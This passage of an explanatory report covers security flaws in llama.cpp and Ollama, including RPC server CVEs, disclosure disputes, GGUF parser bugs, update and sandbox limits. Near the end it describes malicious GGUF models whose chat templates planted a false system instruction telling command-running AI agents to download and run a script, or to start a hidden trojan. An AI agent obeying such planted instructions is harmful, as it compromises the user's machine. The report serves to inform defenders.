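The last flaw, CVE-2026-137567, was a new mistake. It affects builds from b11450 onwards, so the faulty code was added after the March repairs. Min P. Hong of SEWORKS found that the server skipped its address check when the destination of a copy was a tensor with zero elements. The check may have seemed unnecessary because an empty tensor needs no memory, but the server still carried out the copy and could write outside the buffer.

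The project released the fix in b12658 on 24 November, and VulnCheck disclosed the flaw two days later. Faisal calls it the third critical RPC flaw in about five weeks, but does not name the other two or the analysis behind that count.

### Is there evidence of attacks?

The public records for these flaws contain no confirmed attacks, although several of the flaws have been demonstrated. Faisal found no reported exploitation of CVE-2026-137567 by 27 November. VulnCheck's record for CVE-2026-39909 includes a 24 August assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation.

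Code that demonstrates a flaw is more common than recorded attacks. CISA lists a proof of concept for CVE-2024-42479, the arbitrary write from 2024. Exploit Intel gives that flaw an EPSS score of 5.7%, an estimate of the chance that attackers will try to exploit it within 30 days. The score is higher than those of about 90% of scored vulnerabilities. Radical Notion's *ggml-org llama.cpp Vulnerabilities* covers 13 llama.cpp flaws and reports a public exploit for every one, but none is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

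The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. Many RPC servers run on internal networks, and a company that discovers an intrusion there may not publish which flaw the intruder used.

### The maintainers' warning and the case for advisories

The maintainers have mainly responded by telling people not to run the server where an attacker could reach it. The llama.cpp README (2024) already contained a warning against running the server on an open network in August 2024, the month of the first fixes.

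*security : add note about RPC and server functionality* (Georgi Gerganov, 2025) added a similar warning to the project's security policy on 22 April 2025. The first instruction for people who must expose a model to an untrusted network became "Do not use the RPC backend". The same line covers llama-server, which serves a model to other software over a network.

Two weeks earlier, *Possible RCE in llama-cpp on Fedora 42* (Benatto, 2025) had alerted the Linux distribution Fedora to a report of remote code execution through the RPC server. Rohlf credits Ruikai "Patrick" Peng with exploiting a heap overflow in the server. Fedora closed its case on 20 April with a repaired package that still had the build number b4094, followed by Fedora's own revision number. Distributions can add fixes to older builds this way, so their users may have to check the package revision as well as the llama.cpp build.

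According to Rohlf, by July 2025 the project had also stopped issuing security advisories for the RPC server until it had more confidence in the code. The reporter of April's invalid-type crash, for example, first submitted it privately as a security problem, then published it as an ordinary bug after the maintainers explained that the server was experimental. In January 2026 the project narrowed its definition of a vulnerability more generally, in a change by ngxson (2026), in *security*.

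The maintainers made an exception for CVE-2026-34159. Its reporter argued that a working attack on a network service deserved attention regardless of the policy, and the project published an advisory. The reporter also objected to the idea that using the server safely means keeping it off a network, because its purpose is to share work between machines.

llama.cpp's *README.md* makes that purpose clear by describing distributed inference directly below the warning. Distributed inference needs a network, but users can still follow the maintainers' warning by connecting a few machines on an isolated network with no other users, where the port isn't exposed to strangers. The warning is harder to follow on the shared internal network of an office or data centre.

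The policy is most reasonable for simple crashes. Anyone who can connect to a server without authentication can already use its memory and processing time, so being able to crash it adds little. The policy is harder to justify for code execution, which can give the attacker access to files and credentials unrelated to the model. An isolated network reduces that risk, but its operator still needs to know when a serious fix is available.

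The server is also becoming easier to install. Debian's *Enable RPC* (2026) announced in July that the distribution now packages both the RPC component and the server, so its users no longer have to compile them. People who install packaged software often rely on CVE records to learn about security updates, and those records can be late. The fix for CVE-2026-39909 was public on 30 March 2026, but its CVE record did not appear until 21 August, almost five months later. Until then, anyone who had installed b8492 in response to the April record for CVE-2026-34159 had no CVE record showing that they were still 93 builds short of the second fix.

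## Who is responsible for making a downloaded model safe to run?

The llama.cpp project leaves most of this responsibility to the user. Its *Security Policy* recommends always running untrusted models in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine. Untrusted models include any from an unknown developer, and therefore many of the quantized files that volunteers upload to Hugging Face. The maintainers describe themselves as volunteers working on a reasonable-effort basis. They ask researchers to report flaws privately and allow at least 90 days for a fix before publishing.

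The policy also says that the topics covered in its advice on safe use, which include untrusted models, do not count as vulnerabilities. Taken literally, this would make users responsible if they opened a file outside a sandbox and it corrupted memory. The maintainers have not applied the policy that strictly. They fixed the parser flaws of 2024 and later published advisories for two more flaws that a GGUF file could trigger, CVE-2025-49847 and CVE-2026-33298.

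### What the January 2026 policy covers

On 11 January 2026 the project merged pull request 18752, in which ngxson narrowed the scope of the policy. The version that llama.cpp shipped with b8064 differs from the one in b7593 as follows:

| | b7593 | b8064 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Allowed if the reporter discloses it and reviews the report by hand | Allowed as an aid, but no reports written wholly by AI |
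| Demonstration | Not required | Required, as a script or files that work |
| Code covered | No list | `src`, `ggml`, `gguf-py` and parts of `tools/server` |
| Time for a fix | At least 90 days | At least 90 days |

Later that day, ngxson also excluded denial-of-service bugs in llama-server and server features meant for private use. ngxson explained that people use those features on their own machines, much like a desktop app, and that the server's security programme should concern public deployments. But the policy's older advice is not to use llama-server on an untrusted network, so the flaws that the maintainers want reported, those that strangers can reach over the internet, mainly affect people who have not followed that advice.

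The rules on AI and demonstrations respond to a problem that other open-source projects share. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers who use language models to search for flaws. Stanley coordinates security reports for other large projects, which keep a report private for at most 90 days. A day later, Stanley wrote in *Re* (2026) that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

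Requiring a working demonstration lets maintainers quickly dismiss weak reports, such as the AI-generated advisory of May 2026 with its faulty test file. The requirement is also fairly modest, since a file that crashes the program could meet it. But a researcher who finds a missing check by reading the code still has to build such a file, which can take much longer than finding the flaw.

The list covers both the GGUF parser and the RPC code because both are in `ggml`. But safe-use topics are still excluded, including RPC on untrusted networks. The March 2026 advisory for CVE-2026-33298 suggests that the maintainers still treat memory corruption caused by a GGUF file as a vulnerability. Their position on RPC is less clear, because they published the advisory for CVE-2026-34159 only after its reporter argued for an exception.

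The code that reads chat templates is in `common`, which is not on the list. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026) describes a low-severity failed assertion there and notes that the project had not responded to the report. The list may have changed in the more than 4,500 llama.cpp builds since b8064.

### The dispute with Cyera

Researchers at the security company Cyera started reporting flaws to the project in July 2025. By August 2026 they had CVE numbers for ten but had not been able to complete the disclosure process with the maintainers. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) gives the researchers' account. The flaws are mostly outside the GGUF parser and the RPC server, and include uses after free, integer overflows and an out-of-bounds read.

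The project closed several of the reports without a fix, in different circumstances:

- It closed the first, an integer overflow in a library function, after almost six months. The function multiplies a number that the calling program supplies. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about whether the library or the calling program should check it, though the researchers don't report the maintainers' reasons.
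- It closed the reports about an Android sample on the day they arrived. The maintainers had replaced that code three weeks earlier, so they had some grounds for this. Tokarev and Itach consider the problem only partly fixed, because the new code still doesn't stop one thread from freeing memory that another is using.
- It closed a report about llama-server around May 2026, roughly a month after receiving it. That flaw requires an option that unloads an idle model to save memory.

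The maintainers made the first two decisions in the week before they adopted the new policy, so the policy cannot explain them. The server report came later and concerned code the policy covers. The maintainers might have regarded the flaw as a denial-of-service bug, which the policy excludes. The researchers had evidence that the flaw could do more than crash the server, but they did not manage to run their own code.

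In October 2025, Tokarev and Itach also asked MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, for identifiers. MITRE had not assigned any by May 2026, when VulnCheck reserved the ten identifiers. An identifier from VulnCheck shows that VulnCheck accepted the report, whether or not the maintainers agreed with it.

On 1 June the researchers checked build b9445 and found five of the ten flaws still unpatched, so they published their own patches. That check is now six months old, and the five may have been patched since. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630 llama.cpp* (2026) lists b7653 as the last build affected by one of the other flaws, so at least that one was fixed much earlier.

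### How a flaw travels from a file to an application

A GGUF file usually passes from its publisher through a hub, such as Hugging Face, to a runtime, the program that loads and runs the model. Many people use a runtime such as llama.cpp only through an application that includes it and has its own name and updates.

Tokarev and Itach name LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the applications that use llama.cpp. Such applications typically ship with their own copy of the library. When the library's maintainers fix a flaw, the application's developers still have to import the fix and release a new version, and users have to install it. Updating a separate copy of llama.cpp on the same computer doesn't change the one inside the application.

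Copied source code is even harder to update. According to Tokarev and Itach, dozens of projects based their own apps on llama.cpp's Android sample. llama.cpp removed the faulty version in b7446, but this did not fix the copies. Linux distributions also have to track flaws separately. Debian opened its own case, *Bug#1125060* (2026), for CVE-2026-21869, an out-of-bounds write in llama-server, so that its packagers could deal with the version they ship.

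### Ollama's inherited flaws and its own

An application can also add flaws that llama.cpp never had. Ollama is a popular program for downloading and running local models. It is written mainly in the Go language, but it uses C and C++ code, including llama.cpp, for the heavy computation. Researchers have found three relevant flaws in it:

| Flaw | Faulty code | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Text too long for a 32-byte field | `llama/llama.cpp/examples/llava/clip.cpp` | Bundled llama.cpp code |
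| Layer number outside a list | `llama/mllama.cpp` | Apparently Ollama's own |
| Tensor larger than its data (CVE-2026-7482) | `fs/ggml/gguf.go`, `server/quantization.go` | Ollama's own |

The first two come from an audit by the code-analysis company Sonar. Gerste found the 32-byte field first but judged that an attacker could do little with it, because the program did not use the neighbouring data dangerously (*Ollama Remote Code Execution*).

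The more serious flaw was in the code that loaded one family of image-reading models. The loader read the number of layers from the file's metadata and made a list of that length. It then used a second set of numbers from the file to choose which layers to mark, without checking that each number fell within the list. A file with a number too large for the list therefore made the program write to memory outside the list.

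Gerste showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code in a build of Ollama without address randomisation for the main program. Ollama's official releases have that protection. Gerste thought an attack on them was probably possible too, but did not develop one. Ollama removed the faulty code in version 0.7.0, released on 13 May 2025, two days before Sonar reported the flaw. The code was outside the folder that holds Ollama's copy of llama.cpp, which suggests that Ollama's developers wrote it.

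The origin of CVE-2026-7482 is clearer, because GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) places it in two of Ollama's Go files. It arises when someone uploads a GGUF file to an Ollama server and asks the server to quantize it. Ollama calculated the number of elements in each tensor from the dimensions stated in the file, but did not check whether the file contained that much data. If the dimensions were too large, the server read into other parts of its memory and saved their contents in the new model file.

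Go normally stops a program that reads outside a block of memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that Ollama bypassed this protection for the conversion by using Go's `unsafe` package. The conversion routine appears to come from ggml, but it reads as many elements as the calling program specifies. The missing check was in Ollama, so updating llama.cpp's parser would not have helped.

This flaw combines features of both kinds of attack on llama.cpp. The attacker uses a malformed GGUF file but sends it to a server instead of waiting for a victim to open it. The leaked memory could include API keys and other users' conversations, and the attacker could have Ollama upload the resulting file to another server.

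Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet and said Ollama accepts outside connections by default. According to GCVE's record, the default address is 127.0.0.1, which accepts connections only from the same machine, but many people change it. In May 2026, CISA listed no exploitation.

The fix also took a long time to become visible as a security fix. Ollama shared it with Cyera on 25 February 2026 and asked the researchers to get a CVE number themselves. MITRE left their request unresolved, and the CVE record appeared only in early May, after Echo, a company also authorised to assign CVE numbers, issued one.

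On 22 April, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities, published a note on what appears to be the same flaw under another number, CVE-2026-5757. According to the note, *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), CERT/CC had been unable to reach Ollama and no patch was available. If the two flaws are the same, Ollama had written a fix almost two months earlier, and anyone who relied on the note would have wrongly believed there was none.

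### Harmful files that a parser reads correctly

A GGUF file can be dangerous without exploiting a parser flaw. On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF models, none of which relied on memory corruption. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the five repositories had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

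All five used the chat template, which can add text to a conversation without showing it to the user. Three, with 482 downloads in total, added a false system instruction for AI agents that can run commands on a computer. The instruction was to download and run a script.

The other two had a Windows trojan attached after the last tensor. llama.cpp and similar runtimes read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so they ignored the extra bytes and the model worked normally. The template included an instruction for the model to begin its answers with a command that would extract and start the trojan. Loading the model alone could not infect a computer, since someone also had to run the command.

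A parser could detect the attached data by checking where the last tensor ends. The loader for safetensors, another model format, rejects a file whose tensors do not fill it exactly.

The evidence does not fully support the word "victims" in Malspark's headline. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) says the number of infected computers is unknown. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that files downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the template that triggered it.

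The scan's count of five in 3.27 million repositories also gives only a rough idea of how common such files are. Most of those repositories contain no GGUF files, and a scan finds only the kinds of attack it is designed to detect.

Published vulnerabilities suggest a similar balance. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) classified 529 CVEs from 77 projects used to build and run language models. Only six, about 1.1%, were memory corruption in model parsing, including CVE-2024-41130, a crash in the GGUF parser.

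Another 28 came from unsafe loading of formats such as Python's pickle, which can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. GGUF avoids that problem because its parser treats the file's contents as data. Seven more involved prompt templates that could run code on the server. These are counts of reported flaws, not attacks, and they predate the GGUF and RPC flaws of 2026.

### What hashes and updates can do

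The policy advises users to compare a downloaded file's hash with a known-good value. A hash is a short string calculated from the whole file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. A match shows that the user has the expected file, unaltered, but not that the file is harmless, because someone can also publish the hash of a malicious file. If a volunteer quantized the model, the only published hash may come from that volunteer.

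Hashes also help find files already known to be malicious. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick matched the hash of one of the files to a model still available from Ollama's registry. Recording the hash of an approved version would also have protected users from the template that appeared on 26 November, but they would still have had the earlier file, which contained the trojan.

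Malware scans also have gaps. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face scans only files smaller than 2 gigabytes, which leaves out many models. One of the two trojans was also compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for.

Updates directly fix known parser flaws, but many people do not install them. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 publicly reachable language-model services and found that 45.6% had at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. Among Ollama servers, 5,534 of 8,103 (about 68%) had one. Updates can also introduce new flaws, as b11450 did for the RPC server.

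The update mechanism has to be secure too. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported that Ollama's Windows version did not check an update's digital signature before installing it, although the macOS version did. An attacker who controlled the server's reply to an update request could therefore supply a different program. The flaw was still unpatched when the researchers published it after 90 days, and the recommended precaution was to turn off automatic updates. Users who did so had to install fixes for flaws like CVE-2026-7482 by hand.

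### What a sandbox costs

A sandbox can limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has found yet. llamafile, a Mozilla project that packages llama.cpp and a model as a single program, has a built-in sandbox. According to its documentation, after the server starts on Linux, it can answer incoming connections but cannot open new ones, change files or start other programs. If a malicious GGUF file took over the server, the attacker's code would normally be unable to install anything or send data to a machine of the attacker's choosing.

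The protection has limits even when it is on. By default the server can still read any file its user can read, because it may need images or other files whose locations aren't known until a request arrives. An option restricts it to the folders it needs. An attacker who can connect to the server could also try to get data out in its replies.

The sandbox is not active in many common setups. llamafile skips it whenever it loads support for a graphics card, because the card's drivers need access that the sandbox would block. Users can keep the sandbox by running the model on the processor alone, but this is usually much slower. The sandbox is also off in llamafile's default mode, which combines a chat window and a server, and it is unavailable on macOS and Windows. Enabling RPC allows the server to open outgoing connections again.

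Because llamafile imposes these limits on itself, they protect against a malicious model or request but not against a malicious llamafile. Whoever builds a llamafile can leave the sandbox out, so a user who doesn't trust the source needs a separate sandbox, such as a virtual machine.

A sandbox around the runtime also does little against the chat-template attacks that Malspark found, because the runtime only produces text and the harmful command runs wherever the user or the AI agent carries it out. Containing that command requires a separate sandbox for the agent, or a rule that a person must approve each command.
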